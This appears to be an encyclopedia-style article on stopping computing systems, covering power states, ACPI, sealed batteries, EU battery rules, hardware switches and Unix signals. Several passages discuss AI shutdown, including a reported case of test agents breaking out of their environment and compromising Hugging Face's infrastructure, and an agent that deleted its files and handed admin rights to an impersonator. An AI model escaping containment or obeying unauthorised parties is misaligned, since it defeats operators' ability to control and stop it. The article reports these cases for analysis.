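# Off switches: the ability to stop or shut down computing systems

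## What it means to switch a computing system off

An off switch stops what a machine is doing. On a lamp, it pulls two metal contacts apart, which stops the current and puts out the light, whatever the condition of the rest of the lamp. A phone's power button instead sends a request to software, which closes the running programs, writes unsaved data to storage, and then signals the power circuitry to turn the chips off. The request usually succeeds, but even then some chips may stay on.

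Classen, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Evil Never Sleeps*, reverse-engineered recent iPhones to find out what happens after the owner switches one off. On the iPhone 11, 12 and 13, the operating system resets the Bluetooth chip during shutdown, loads it with 96 broadcast keys and cuts its own link to the chip. The chip then runs on its own, broadcasting under each key for 15 minutes so that nearby Apple devices can report the phone's location. The phone therefore transmits for 24 hours while it appears to be off. After a shutdown caused by a low battery, the broadcasts last a little over five hours. A more recent trade-press guide, BGR's *How 'Find My Phone' Still Works Even When Your Battery Is Dead*, gives the same two figures. The owner can decline the service in the shutdown dialogue, but software has to carry out that choice, and no software change can remove the power circuitry's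 ability to supply each chip separately.

Designers gave up switches that cut the power directly, as a lamp's does, because a device that writes to its own storage can lose data or fail to restart if the power stops during a write. A slower shutdown gives the device time to finish writing.

The lamp is an even worse guide to whether a larger system is off. An online service may run on thousands of machines, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system may act through accounts on computers that its operator does not own. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects to the phrase "kill switch" for this reason. In his view, it makes stopping look purely mechanical and binary, a single act that takes a machine from running to not running.

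### The layers of a system

A desktop computer running a small program that bids in online auctions can be stopped, in whole or in part, at several levels. At the lowest, pulling the plug cuts the power and ends everything on the computer, including the bidding. At the hardware level, a circuit may power some chips and not others, as when an iPhone's Bluetooth chip is on and its main processor is off. The operating system, the software that manages all the other programs, can close every one of them and then turn the machine off. The user can also end only the bidding program, but the computer stays on, and a timer or another program may start the bidding again. If the user unplugs the network cable, the program goes on calculating bids but none of them arrives. A bid that the auction house accepted before the user pulled the plug still stands in its records, and only the auction house can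 cancel it.

A stop at a lower layer of this stack shuts down more and depends on fewer other parts working. At a higher layer, the user can end the bidding and keep the letter open in another window, but only while every layer underneath works properly. If the operating system freezes, for example, it can't close a program. Stopping the program at any layer of this computer also doesn't affect a second copy on someone else's computer.

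AI systems have the same layers, though some go by different names. An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, stored in a file that people can copy like any other. Inference means running the model to produce output. A harness is the ordinary software that calls the model, holds its credentials (passwords and digital keys) and carries out its requests. An AI agent is a model joined to a harness so that it can take actions over several steps with little supervision.

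The distinction between model and harness matters for stopping a system. When a model is instructed to send an email, Perez points out, it produces only a request; the harness sends the email, because it has access to the account. Likewise, output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a harness executes it. The harness is conventional software, so whatever the model produces, the operator can stop the harness by conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

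### Words for different kinds of stop

*Stop* is the broadest term, covering any act that ends or suspends something a system is doing, such as pausing a download, whether or not the machine stays on. A *shutdown* is an orderly stop in which the whole system saves its state and closes its tasks first.

Shutdown is a process, distinct from the state in which it leaves the system. *Hard off* means a physical break in the power supply that works regardless of what the software does. The manual page *Power Management*, written for a computer terminal, describes this state as "entered and left by mechanical means" and gives the example of moving a large red switch. No current runs through the circuits, so a technician can work on the machine safely.

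Software or firmware (the software built into a device's chips) puts a machine into *soft off* on request, leaving some circuits powered. The UEFI Forum's *Waking and Sleeping*, a chapter of the industry standard for power management known as ACPI, describes this state as a "logical off". The machine is unsafe to take apart because parts of it may still carry power, and either the power button or a remote signal can start it again. For one of its boards, Intel lists the devices in this state as having "no power except for wake-up logic". Pulling the plug puts a machine into hard off without a shutdown, while a desktop that is shut down from the menu every evening may not reach hard off for years.

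An *emergency stop* is meant to end a danger quickly through one human action that overrides other functions. The definition comes from machinery, where ISO (2006), the international standards body, described a function that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress and is started by "a single human action". The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that the function be available at all times and override other functions without impairing other protective measures. A shutdown takes time to protect data and equipment, whereas the designer of an emergency stop may accept damage to equipment to prevent an injury. An emergency stop is not always a hard off, because some machines need power to brake, and engineers sort stops into categories accordingly.

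*Kill switch* is the popular name for any means of forcing a stop. It covers things that have little else in common, so anyone who uses the term has to specify which kind of stop they mean. Boaters use it for the cord that cuts the engine if the driver falls overboard, and phone makers use it for a feature that lets an owner disable a stolen phone remotely. The term also appears in the title of a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act.

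A *remote shutdown* is a stop that somebody, often not the user, orders over a network. The machine may end in soft off, lose power completely or only lock its screen. The order needs a working connection and a device or program at the far end to carry it out, so it cannot reach a stolen phone without reception.

Finally, *fail-safe* describes a design in which a fault or a loss of power leads to the safe state. For example, air pressure holds a truck's brakes off, so a burst line applies them. Many emergency stop buttons work the same way. Current flows through the button during normal running, so a broken wire stops the machine just as a press would. This design helps only where a safe state exists, and an aircraft in flight has no such state to enter when its engines lose power.

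### Five questions to ask of any off switch

Perez breaks the technical side of stopping into what can be stopped, where, by whom, how quickly, and with what risk of collateral harm. Mostly the same factors separate a good off switch from a poor one in any computing system.

The *reach* of a stop is how much of the activity it ends, including activity in copies and connected services. A stop has *independence* if it works without the cooperation of the system being stopped. A power strip can cut power to a computer whatever the computer is doing, while a phone's power button mostly relies on the phone to respond.

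*Authority* covers both who is able to order a stop and who is entitled to, and these can be different people. In one case that Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him.

*Speed* is measured from the first sign of harm to the end of the activity, including the time people take to notice and decide. If nobody presses the button for twenty minutes, the stop is slow even if the button acts in a tenth of a second. *Aftermath* is what the stop leaves behind, such as lost data, finished actions, queued tasks or people without a service.

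| | Reach | Independence | Authority | Speed | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop on a power strip | All of that computer, nothing beyond it | Full: the switch breaks the mains supply | Anyone in the room | Almost instant once someone acts | Unsaved work gone, perhaps damaged files |
| Sealed phone | Screen, apps and main processor; on some models not Bluetooth | Low: software handles the request, and the battery stays in | Whoever holds the phone, within limits set by the passcode | Seconds for most functions, up to a day for the last radio signal | Data saved; the owner is out of contact |
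| Web service with copies in three data centres | One copy per site, unless the operator stops all three | High if staff cut power or network; lower through the service's own controls | The operator, and the data centres' owners | Quick with a rehearsed procedure, slow without one | Customers without a service, transactions half finished |
| Program that anyone may download and run | Only the copies on machines that the person stopping it controls | High for each copy, but no switch covers them all | Each owner for one copy, nobody for the whole | Downloads can end at once; existing copies may run indefinitely | Copies remain, ready to start again |

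Switching off the desktop is almost as simple as switching off the lamp. The phone is harder because it runs on its own battery, though making the battery removable would solve most of that problem. Stopping the web service is more an organisational problem than a physical one, because somebody knows where the three copies are and has the right to stop them. If the operator cuts power to one site, the other two may take over its traffic, which is why operators keep copies.

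Each owner of the downloadable program can easily stop their own copy, but nobody has a list of the owners. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a similar problem for AI. Shutting down systems confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically, but shutting down one that has spread widely over personal computers would be much harder. Authorities would first have to find the machines, for instance by their internet addresses, and the search could prove "very difficult or effectively impossible".

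In its discussion of a worldwide off switch, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how far a model can spread before it can no longer be shut down. One threshold it suggests is a model so capable that releasing its weights for anyone to download would make such a switch impossible. On that view, the model would have to be stopped before its release.

### Stopping and undoing

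Stopping a computing system ends its activity but doesn't undo what it has already done. If a program has been deleting the wrong files, stopping it saves the remaining files but doesn't restore the deleted ones. Recovery requires separate measures, such as a backup, a refund or a recall notice, most of which someone must have prepared beforehand. Cutting the power can make recovery harder because it erases whatever the computer held only in working memory, which may include the best record of what the program did.

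The gap grows when other people and systems build on the output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, where operators can disconnect it or revoke its permissions. On this account, the argument for a simple off switch holds if people notice the danger in time, can trace it to components they have access to, and can interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Once the activity spreads to other organisations, or others have acted on the results, switching off the original system may still help, but the wider process may continue and its consequences remain.

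In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later. Hugging Face could block the intrusion at its end, but it could not switch off the agents at their source because it did not know whose they were.

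### When a stop does harm

The third condition, that a stop must not create a greater hazard, often fails outside computing. An escalator that halts without cause can throw its riders. An abrupt stop at a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed sequence.

Switching off a computing system can cause harm when people or machines depend on it from one second to the next. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a car, where a specialised system has to take over when the automated driver shuts down. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of certain AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". It would also have required them to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as *Confronting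 Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records.

A stop can also affect more people than the danger warranted. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could technically stop the service within hours, but it could not sort its users by nationality, Perez reports, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until July 1.

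## How the power switch became a request to software

The first personal computers had the same kind of switch as a lamp. The IBM PC of 1981 had a red paddle on the side of its power supply, and switching it off cut the mains power whatever the software was doing. In *The Power Switch*, Walker (1994) made fun of computer manuals by explaining at length that one position of such a switch turns the computer on, the other turns it off, and neither does anything unless the computer is plugged in.

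Intel, Microsoft and Toshiba published the first edition of the ACPI power standard in 1996. Its table of contents, in the UEFI Forum's *ACPI 1*, includes a section headed "New Meanings for the Power Button". Around the same time, according to the web guide *personal computer power buttons*, manufacturers moved the mains switch from the front of the machine to the back and replaced it with a push button that only sends a signal.

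### Teaching the computer to cut its own power

For some years users had to tell Windows to shut down, wait, and then switch off the power themselves. In *Why is there a screen that says "It is now safe to..."*, Microsoft engineer Raymond Chen (2016) explains that Windows 95 told people when they could turn the computer off because, after shutting Windows down, they did not know what to do next. Chen once sat on a plane beside a passenger whose laptop could not cut its own power. After each shutdown the screen offered only a Restart button, so the passenger clicked it and Windows started again. When Chen suggested using the power switch, the passenger objected that the menu was the proper way to shut down.

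To turn off a computer, software needed a way to send the command and a power supply that would respond to it. Advanced Power Management (APM), which Intel and Microsoft introduced in 1992, let the operating system send the command by calling a routine in the firmware, which then cut the power on machines whose hardware allowed it.

Intel's ATX design of 1995 gave desktops power supplies that the motherboard could switch off. An ATX supply has one small output that is live whenever the supply has mains power, and several large ones that feed the processor, memory and disks. The large outputs run only while the motherboard connects a particular wire to ground. At the end of a shutdown, the motherboard breaks that connection and the large outputs stop. The design is fail-safe if the wire snaps, because the computer turns off, but it does not protect against a faulty motherboard that keeps the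 wire grounded.

Under APM, the firmware made many of the decisions about power, with little information about what the user's programs were doing. ACPI moved those decisions into the operating system, where that information is available. The UEFI Forum's *Introduction* to the standard illustrates the benefit with a telephone-answering program, which registers that it must be able to wake and take a call within one second. When the user presses the "off" button, the computer stays partly on, in the deepest sleep that still meets this condition.

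An Intel chipset manual, *IFB Power Management*, records that ACPI and an industry standard called PC 97 made soft off compulsory on new desktops.

### What a sudden power cut costs

Storage is much slower than memory, so an operating system collects changes in memory, reports to the program that the save has succeeded, and writes the changes to the disk in batches some seconds later. Power saving can lengthen the delay. The UEFI Forum describes a possible policy under which a word processor's background saves wait until the disk powers up for some other reason. Cutting the power destroys any changes that have not yet been written to the disk.

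The damage can go beyond the last few seconds of work, because a single save consists of several writes. A file system, the software that organises a disk, keeps the text of a file in blocks of fixed size. It also records the file's length, which blocks belong to it and which are free. Saving a file can change all of these, and the power may fail between any two changes.

Suppose someone revises a 12-kilobyte letter, which fills three 4-kilobyte blocks, and clicks Save at noon. Their word processor is carelessly written and empties the existing file before putting the new text into it. The operating system updates the file's records on the disk after 5 seconds and writes the text after 30.

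- If the power fails 2 seconds after noon, the disk still holds yesterday's letter, and the author loses only the revision.
- At 10 seconds, the disk holds a letter of zero length. The new text was only in memory, and the file system has already marked the old blocks as free, so the author has lost both versions.
- At 30 seconds, in the middle of the write, the disk may hold one block of the new letter and not the other two.
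- At one minute, the cut does the letter no harm.

Contradictory records can spread the damage to other files. If the letter's entry lists a block that another record still shows as free, the file system may later put part of a photograph there, overwriting the letter.

Many file systems reduce this risk with a journal. Before changing its records, the file system writes a list of the intended changes, and after a power cut it uses the list to finish or discard them. Journals often cover only the records and not the text, so the records may be intact after a power cut while the letter itself is empty. A well-designed word processor writes the new version to a second file, waits for confirmation that it is on the disk, and then swaps the names. Solid-state drives also rearrange data internally, so a power cut can interrupt them even when the computer is idle. Some contain capacitors that keep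 them running long enough to finish.

An orderly shutdown avoids most of this trouble.

### The four global states

The UEFI Forum's *ACPI Hardware Specification* defines four global states, G0 to G3, for the whole machine. A second series, S1 to S5, subdivides the states between working and having no power.

| State | What still runs | What happens to the user's session | Way back to work |
|---|---|---|---|
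| G0, working | Processor and devices, some of them at reduced power | It continues | None needed |
| G1, sleeping (S1 to S4) | No programs; some devices can send a wake signal | It stays in memory, or on disk in S4 | Resume where it stopped |
| G2, soft off (S5) | The circuits needed for a restart | It ends | Full start, from the button or a remote signal |
| G3, mechanical off | A clock, on its own small battery | It ends | Someone restores the power, then a full start |

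Neither the hardware nor the operating system preserves the session in S5, so it is not a sleep state, despite its number. The UEFI Forum notes that the hardware is in almost the same condition in S5 as in S4, which is usually called hibernation. A person at the desk may not be able to tell the last three states apart. According to *G1 Sleeping*, a help page from NCR, which makes shop tills and cash machines, even a sleeping computer "appears to be off".

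Any loss of power, whether from a pulled plug or a grid failure, puts the machine in G3, ACPI's term for hard off. No signal can wake the machine from this state, according to Intel's *PCH and System Power States*. A machine can also reach G3 through an orderly shutdown, in which the operating system closes everything and then displays a message asking the user to remove the power. ACPI therefore still allows a shutdown to end in one of two ways, with the Windows 95 screen or with an automatic move to S5.

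### From the button to the power supply

On a desktop, the front power button usually connects to the chipset, the chips that link the processor to the rest of the machine. On a laptop, it usually connects to the embedded controller, a small processor with its own firmware that also manages things like the keyboard and battery charging. When the user presses the button briefly, this hardware records the press in a status bit and interrupts the main processor.

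The operating system then has to find out what caused the interrupt. In one design, the status bit is at a fixed address that the operating system can read directly. In the other, the manufacturer can put the bit almost anywhere but has to supply a short program for reading it, which the operating system runs through an interpreter. The UEFI Forum points out that the fixed design is more likely to work after a crash because it does not need the interpreter.

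Next, the operating system checks the user's settings, which determine whether a press shuts the computer down, puts it to sleep or does nothing. These settings can be misleading. According to *personal computer power buttons*, the Windows 7 option called "power button action" controls a button in the Start menu, not the physical one.

If the setting is to shut down, the operating system closes the programs and writes out their data. It then runs another of the manufacturer's routines, which can notify the embedded controller of the shutdown so that it cuts power to the parts in the right order. Finally, the operating system writes the code for S5 into a control register and sets one more bit, and the hardware turns off the main supply.

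The power therefore stays on until the operating system has handled the request. If Windows has frozen, the button's signal still arrives, but Windows cannot respond to it, according to How-To Geek.

### Holding the button down

ACPI includes an override for a frozen machine. If the user holds the power button for more than four seconds, the hardware moves the machine to soft off without any action by the operating system. *ACPI 2 Errata 1.5*, by Compaq, Intel, Microsoft, Phoenix and Toshiba, justifies the override by citing "various rare, but problematic, situations".

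Some computers take longer to shut off when the user holds down the power button. Intel's *Event Input Signals and Their Usage* gives a range of 4 to 14 seconds for one of its chipsets, and 9 to 10 seconds in certain cases just after the computer has gone to sleep or restarted. A user who lets go after five seconds may wrongly conclude that the override is broken.

The UEFI Forum calls the power-button override "fail-safe" in its specification, but a frozen computer keeps running until somebody holds the button. Doing so risks unsaved data about as much as pulling the plug does, but leaves the computer in soft off, with its standby circuits still powered.

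Holding down the power button for four seconds overrides the operating system, but on modern laptops the embedded controller usually has to count the seconds. In *Sixth mechanism* (2011), Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who posts as mjg59, described a Vaio laptop on which this override failed after a Linux crash, when a user needs it. The controller was blinking the laptop's lights, and each blink erased its record that the button was down, so the count never reached four seconds.

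Paprocki (2008), in *ACPI "Soft-off" power button only rebooting system, not powering off*, reported a different fault, in which holding the power button for four seconds restarted his PC instead of turning it off. The button worked correctly under Windows XP and during the firmware's start-up checks, and the fault appeared only once Linux had started. It persisted after Linux had halted, so Linux had apparently left the hardware in a state that changed what the button did.

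These two users' accounts of particular machines show that the override depends on firmware and hardware settings that can be wrong, but not how often overrides fail. When the override fails on a desktop, the user can still unplug the machine.

### What stays on after soft off

In soft off, the power supply's small output stays live because the circuit behind the front button needs power to turn the machine on again. On many computers, this output powers other things too.

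The network card can start a computer that has been shut down, if the owner or the manufacturer has enabled a feature called wake-on-LAN. The card checks incoming traffic for six bytes with every bit set to one, followed by the card's address repeated sixteen times. When this pattern arrives, the card signals the motherboard and the computer starts. The basic pattern contains no password, so anyone who knows the address and can get the message onto the local network can start the machine.

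Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own processor, memory and software, and often its own network socket. It runs on standby power, and an administrator can use it remotely to start the server, force it off or view its screen. Many business PCs have a comparable controller built into the chipset. When one of these machines is in soft off, its main processor has stopped, but the controller may still be running and connected to the network.

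Shutting down from the menu normally stops the user's programs, but the machine may still turn back on or remain connected to the network. Under ACPI, for example, the operating system disables its clock alarm before entering soft off, but many machines have a separate firmware alarm that can start them at a set time.

*Personal computer power buttons* explains that the international standard for power symbols reserves a complete circle for a switch that physically interrupts the power. A circle with a gap at the top and a line through the gap marks a standby button, which cannot turn the whole machine off. Desktops with a circle-marked switch usually have it at the back, on the power supply.

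### Data safety against independence

Every software shutdown protects files that a mains switch might damage, but it also makes switching off depend on the software. That is a problem when the software freezes or the user has reason to distrust it. Malicious software could darken the screen, stop the fans and keep running, and the user might not notice. A switch that cuts the mains supply to a desktop stops any software, including malicious software.

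The owner of a desktop can both protect the data and reach hard off by shutting down from the menu, waiting for the machine to finish and then turning off the switch at the back. The on-screen instructions in Windows 95 gave the same sequence. It takes longer than using the mains switch alone, and if a program blocks the shutdown, the owner still has to decide when to give up on the unsaved data.

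The trade-off is worse on a machine with no mechanical switch. ACPI offers the four-second override as a substitute, but the override relies on some of the same firmware that may be at fault. The standard once referred to a government requirement for mechanical off, but *ACPI 4 Errata A* (Hewlett-Packard, Intel, Microsoft, Phoenix and Toshiba, April 2010) removed the reference. Unplugging a laptop with a sealed battery does not cut the power either, so a user whose override fails may have to wait for the battery to run down.

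## Removable batteries and switches for cameras, microphones and radios

Until the late 2000s, owners could usually shut down a frozen laptop by unplugging the charger and unlatching the battery from the underside, which left the laptop in hard off. Phone batteries were even easier to remove. The owner slid off the back cover and lifted the battery out, which stopped the processor, screen and radios at once.

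Removing a phone's battery, like unplugging a desktop computer, cut the power regardless of what the software was doing and put unsaved data at risk. Anyone holding the phone could do it in seconds. Unlike pressing a power button, it also proved that the phone was off, so someone going into a confidential meeting did not have to trust what the screen showed.

### Why makers sealed the battery in

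Apple's first iPhone, in 2007, had no battery door. Apple also left the door off the MacBook Air in 2008 and the MacBook Pro in 2009, and other makers of thin laptops followed over the next few years. Samsung kept removable batteries in its main Galaxy phones through the S5 in 2014 and dropped them with the S6 in 2015.

The makers' main argument was that built-in batteries save space. A removable battery needs a rigid shell because people handle it, and the device needs a compartment, contacts and a door. A built-in battery can be a soft pouch in whatever shape fits, so the device can be thinner or the battery larger. When Apple sealed the battery into the 17-inch MacBook Pro, it advertised up to eight hours on a charge and a battery good for 1,000 recharges.

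According to Cnews.cz's *Vyměnitelné baterie se vracejí*, a Czech report on new European rules, Nintendo now sells a European version of its Switch 2 games console with a back panel that comes off with an ordinary screwdriver. The redesign reduced the battery's capacity by about 1%, from 5,220 to 5,172 milliampere-hours. A phone would probably lose more because it is thinner than a console.

Makers also cited water resistance as a reason for sealing batteries in. A battery door has a rubber seal, and water can get in if the owner doesn't close it properly. Glue makes a watertight phone easier to build, but phones with removable batteries can also resist water. Samsung's S5 withstood immersion with a removable battery, while the sealed S6 that replaced it had no water rating. Samsung still combines a removable battery with water resistance in its XCover phones for outdoor work.

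Critics of sealed batteries are mainly concerned about repair and waste. A rechargeable battery wears out after hundreds of charges, often before the rest of the device. Right to Repair Europe, a coalition that campaigns for repairable products, argues that a product can outlast its first battery if that battery is replaceable. A sealed battery may also end up in the bin with the product. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines to facilitate the harmonised application of provisions* (2025) warn that small lithium batteries thrown away inside greeting cards, wearables or electronic cigarettes may cause fires at waste plants.

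Fewer people need to be certain that their phone is off, and sealed phones offer them only a partial substitute for removing the battery. Classen and colleagues found that an iPhone's buttons connect to the power circuitry, so pressing them can reset the phone from any state. This fixes a freeze, but the phone then restarts. Letting the battery run flat is also unreliable, because the phone shuts down before the battery is empty, to protect it from damage, and the remaining charge can run a few chips for hours.

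### What a dark screen shows

A dark screen does not prove that a phone is off. The phone may be in any state from sleep to hard off, or malicious software may be imitating a shutdown, as a leaked US intelligence tool did on smart televisions.

A switched-off iPhone can still be located by its Bluetooth signal, and its contactless-payment chip can also stay on after some shutdowns. Classen and colleagues found that which radios stay on depends on how the phone shuts down. The payment chip loses power if the owner switches the phone off, but can stay on for up to five hours if the battery runs low. This lets the owner still catch a train or unlock a car with the phone. The Wi-Fi and mobile-network chips stay off in both cases, although the power circuitry could keep them running.

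The team also showed that the Bluetooth chip did not check who had written the software it loaded and would accept an altered version. An intruder who already controlled the phone could therefore leave a program running on the chip after shutdown, for instance to report the phone's location to someone else. The study gave no evidence that anyone was doing this. Such a program could not listen in, because sound from the microphone passes through a processor that uses too much power to stay on after shutdown.

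Owners can also believe that a phone is findable when it isn't. In some tests, the phone indicated that it would remain findable after shutdown but sent no signal because the set-up had failed. Three phones that the team had switched off during charging restarted by themselves some hours later, after the team had unplugged them.

An owner who completes the shutdown and declines the location service can reasonably assume that the programs have stopped and the radios aren't transmitting, provided nobody has tampered with the phone. But if an intruder controls it, the shutdown dialogue doesn't show that the phone is off. A phone that only appears to be off will drain its battery noticeably, but a single radio chip uses too little power for the owner to notice. The iPhone has no built-in tool for checking, so the owner would need separate equipment that detects radio transmissions. In 2016 the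 engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang and the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden designed a monitor that attached to the circuit board of an iPhone 6. Since the iPhone 11, the board has had two layers soldered together, which makes attaching such a monitor riskier.

A Faraday bag is a simpler option. Its conductive lining blocks radio waves, although small gaps can let a good deal of signal through. The phone also keeps running inside the bag, so a compromised phone could record a nearby conversation and send it later.

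These tests covered iPhones up to the 13 series and iOS 15. Google has since added location after power-off to its own phones, from the Pixel 8 onwards. Classen and colleagues recommended that Apple add a physical switch to disconnect the battery, so that users could cut the power as they once did by removing it.

### The European battery rule

The European Union (EU) has legislated to bring back removable batteries, though for other reasons. From February 18, 2027, Article 11 of the Batteries Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1542* (2023), requires companies that put a product with a portable battery on the market to ensure that the user can readily remove and replace the battery at any time in the product's life. A portable battery is a sealed one that weighs no more than 5 kilograms and is not for vehicles or industry, so the rule covers ordinary laptops.

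A battery can count as "readily" removable even if the user needs a screwdriver, another tool on general sale, or a special tool that comes free with the product. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes this user as an adult with no particular experience of changing batteries. Removal must not require heat, solvents or tools that only the maker can supply. Makers therefore don't have to bring back covers that snap off by hand. They can use screws, clips or pull-away adhesive strips, as Cnews.cz notes.

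Article 11 also requires companies to keep spare batteries available at a reasonable price for at least five years after the last unit of a model goes on the market. It forbids them from using software to block a compatible replacement. The Commission's example is "parts-pairing", in which a device rejects a new battery, or loses some functions, until the maker links the two remotely.

Phones and tablets come under separate ecodesign rules, which took effect in June 2025 and prevail over Article 11 on who must be able to change the battery. Normally an untrained person must be able to do it, but a maker may design the phone for someone with basic repair skills if the battery and phone are durable enough. According to OKDiario's *La UE cambia las reglas de los móviles*, the battery must keep 83% of its capacity after 500 charging cycles and 80% after 1,000, and the phone must meet stricter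 requirements on dust and water. Cnews.cz expects many robust high-end phones to stay glued shut as a result. Phones, which are the devices people are most likely to carry into a confidential meeting, are therefore among the most likely to keep sealed batteries.

| Products | Who must be able to change the battery | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Most products with a portable battery, such as laptops and games consoles | The user | Tools on general sale must be enough |
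| Phones and tablets | An untrained person, or someone with basic repair skills | The second option requires a more durable battery and device |
| Electric toothbrushes, some wearables and toys, food thermometer probes, medicine pumps worn on the body | An independent professional | The exception must be necessary for safety; for toys it ends on July 31, 2030 |
| Pacemakers, hearing aids, ten-year smoke alarms, payment terminals | Nobody | The power supply must be continuous, for safety or to protect data |

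The exceptions in the last row exist because some products would be hazardous if users could easily disconnect the battery. A smoke alarm without its battery gives no warning, and a payment terminal may need constant power to protect the data it holds.

Most of the entries in the third row are recent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), adopted on July 14, added wearables, toys and several specialised products to the original exceptions for wet appliances and medical imaging equipment. According to Cnews.cz, it took effect on November 11. A wearable qualifies only if opening it could compromise its safety, durability or water resistance, and if it either is too small for the user to handle the battery safely or depends on a compact sealed case. The Commission was concerned that makers pack some of these batteries so tightly that a user might pierce one while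 removing it.

In *Safeguarding the EU’s leadership in wearable technology under the Batteries Regulation* (2026), the computer industry trade association CCIA Europe called the draft exception for wearables insufficient because it was only partial. Even an exempt smartwatch must have a battery that an independent repairer can replace.

The European Commission published its latest official guidance, *Guidelines to facilitate the harmonised application of provisions* (2026), on the same day as the new exceptions. Cooley's *EU Batteries Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft from that spring, describes two changes. The draft listed earbuds, smart glasses and watches among the products that could count as wet appliances if they met all the tests for that exception. It also treated power banks and charging cases as batteries in their own right, which would put them outside Article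 11. The Commission noted in the 2025 edition that its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

None of these documents lists user control as a purpose. The regulation's stated objectives are a working internal market and the protection of health and the environment. In its *Public consultation on adding exemptions to the rule on portable batteries* (2026), the Commission justified the rule as a way to make products last longer and used batteries easier to collect. A laptop can comply even if removing its battery means undoing ten screws. That is adequate for a repair and would eventually get a frozen machine to hard off, but it is much too slow for someone who wants to stop a recording.

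### Switches that cut one part

Users often want to turn off only the microphone, the camera or a radio and keep the rest of the device running. They usually do this with a software setting. If a user denies an app access to the camera, the operating system refuses the app's requests. This works against an ordinary app, but an intruder who controls the operating system can ignore the setting.

A setting may also do less than its label suggests. On iPhones since 2017, tapping the Wi-Fi button in the quick-settings panel disconnects the phone from its current network but leaves the radio on for other functions. The phone can join networks again the next day. To turn the radio off, the user has to use the full settings menu.

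A hardware switch breaks the power or signal line to the part it controls. The Librem 5, a phone from the American company Purism, has three on its side: one for the cameras and microphone, one for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and one for the mobile-network modem. When all three are off, the phone also cuts power to satellite positioning and the motion sensors. The PinePhone, from the hardware maker Pine64, has separate switches for the microphone and each camera, as well as for the radios. This lets its owner choose more precisely what to turn off, but the switches are tiny and sit under the back cover, so they take longer to use.

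Apple's recent laptops have a similar hardware disconnect that cuts off the microphone when the lid is closed. Apple states that no software can then turn the microphone back on, even software with full control of the operating system. The camera stays connected because the closed lid already blocks its view. The owner doesn't have to remember to flip a switch, but gets no protection while the laptop is open, whereas a Librem owner can switch off the microphone and camera at any time.

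These switches are highly independent and deliberately narrow in reach. Switching off the phone's microphone doesn't affect the one in a laptop on the same table. Switching off the modem stops location tracking through the mobile network but also stops incoming calls, including urgent ones.

A sliding switch on the outside of a device may only send a request to software, like a modern power button, instead of working as a hardware switch. The user cannot tell the difference by looking. Purism and Pine64 publish circuit diagrams, so a technician can check where the wires go. A plastic shutter avoids the problem for a camera because the user can see that it covers the lens, but there is no such simple cover for a microphone.

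An indicator light tells the user that a camera or microphone is on but does not turn it off, and its value depends on what controls it. A phone's operating system displays the coloured dot that appears when an app is recording, so an intruder who controls the system may be able to suppress the dot.

Even a separate light can fail if its circuit passes through something that software can change. In 2013 Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway, researchers at Johns Hopkins University, turned on the cameras of Apple laptops from about 2008 without turning on the light. The light was supposed to come on whenever the image sensor left standby, but they reprogrammed the camera's controller so that the sensor ignored the standby signal and took pictures while the light stayed off. A light on the sensor's power line would have been harder to defeat, because powering the sensor would also have powered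 the light.

A recording light, even a reliable one, helps only if someone is looking at it, and by then the recording has begun. Amazon's Echo speakers instead have a red light that turns on when the mute button cuts power to the microphones. Amazon says the circuit can power the light or the microphones, but not both. If so, a red light means the microphones have no power, and the owner can check it before starting a private conversation.

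## Stopping a running program

Users rarely need to cut power to any part of a computer to stop it from doing something. Usually one program is at fault, and the operating system can end just that program because it runs each one as a separate *process*. A process is the program together with the memory, open files and network connections it is using. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides processor time among the processes.

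To end a process, the kernel gives it no more processor time, closes its files and connections, and takes back its memory. The program doesn't have to cooperate. Even a program in an endless loop can't monopolize the processor, because a hardware timer interrupts it many times a second and returns control to the kernel.

### Signals

Linux, macOS and other Unix-like systems control processes with short numbered messages called signals. The Linux manual's *signal(7)* page lists more than thirty, most of which end the process by default. For nearly all of them, a programmer can replace the default by ignoring the signal or by writing a handler, which is code that runs when the signal arrives. A process can also block a signal, and the kernel then holds it until the process unblocks it. If a user sends a blocked signal ten times, the process later receives it once.

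SIGTERM (signal 15) is the usual way to ask a program to exit. A database might respond by refusing new queries, completing the current ones, writing its data to disk and exiting. A badly written program may ignore the request, and a frozen one may never finish running its handler. The `kill` command sends SIGTERM unless the user names another signal. *Signals*, a chapter of a guide to the Bash command line, recommends starting with the least dangerous signal.

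SIGKILL, signal number 9, ends a process without running any more of the program's own code. According to the Linux manual, a program cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP. SIGSTOP freezes a process until another signal resumes it, which is useful when an administrator wants to inspect a suspicious program before ending it.

SIGKILL usually causes less data loss than a power cut because the operating system keeps running and still writes to disk anything the program has already passed to it. Data in the program's own memory is lost, and a save may be left half finished. The program may also leave behind a file that marks a resource as in use, which can prevent the next copy from starting.

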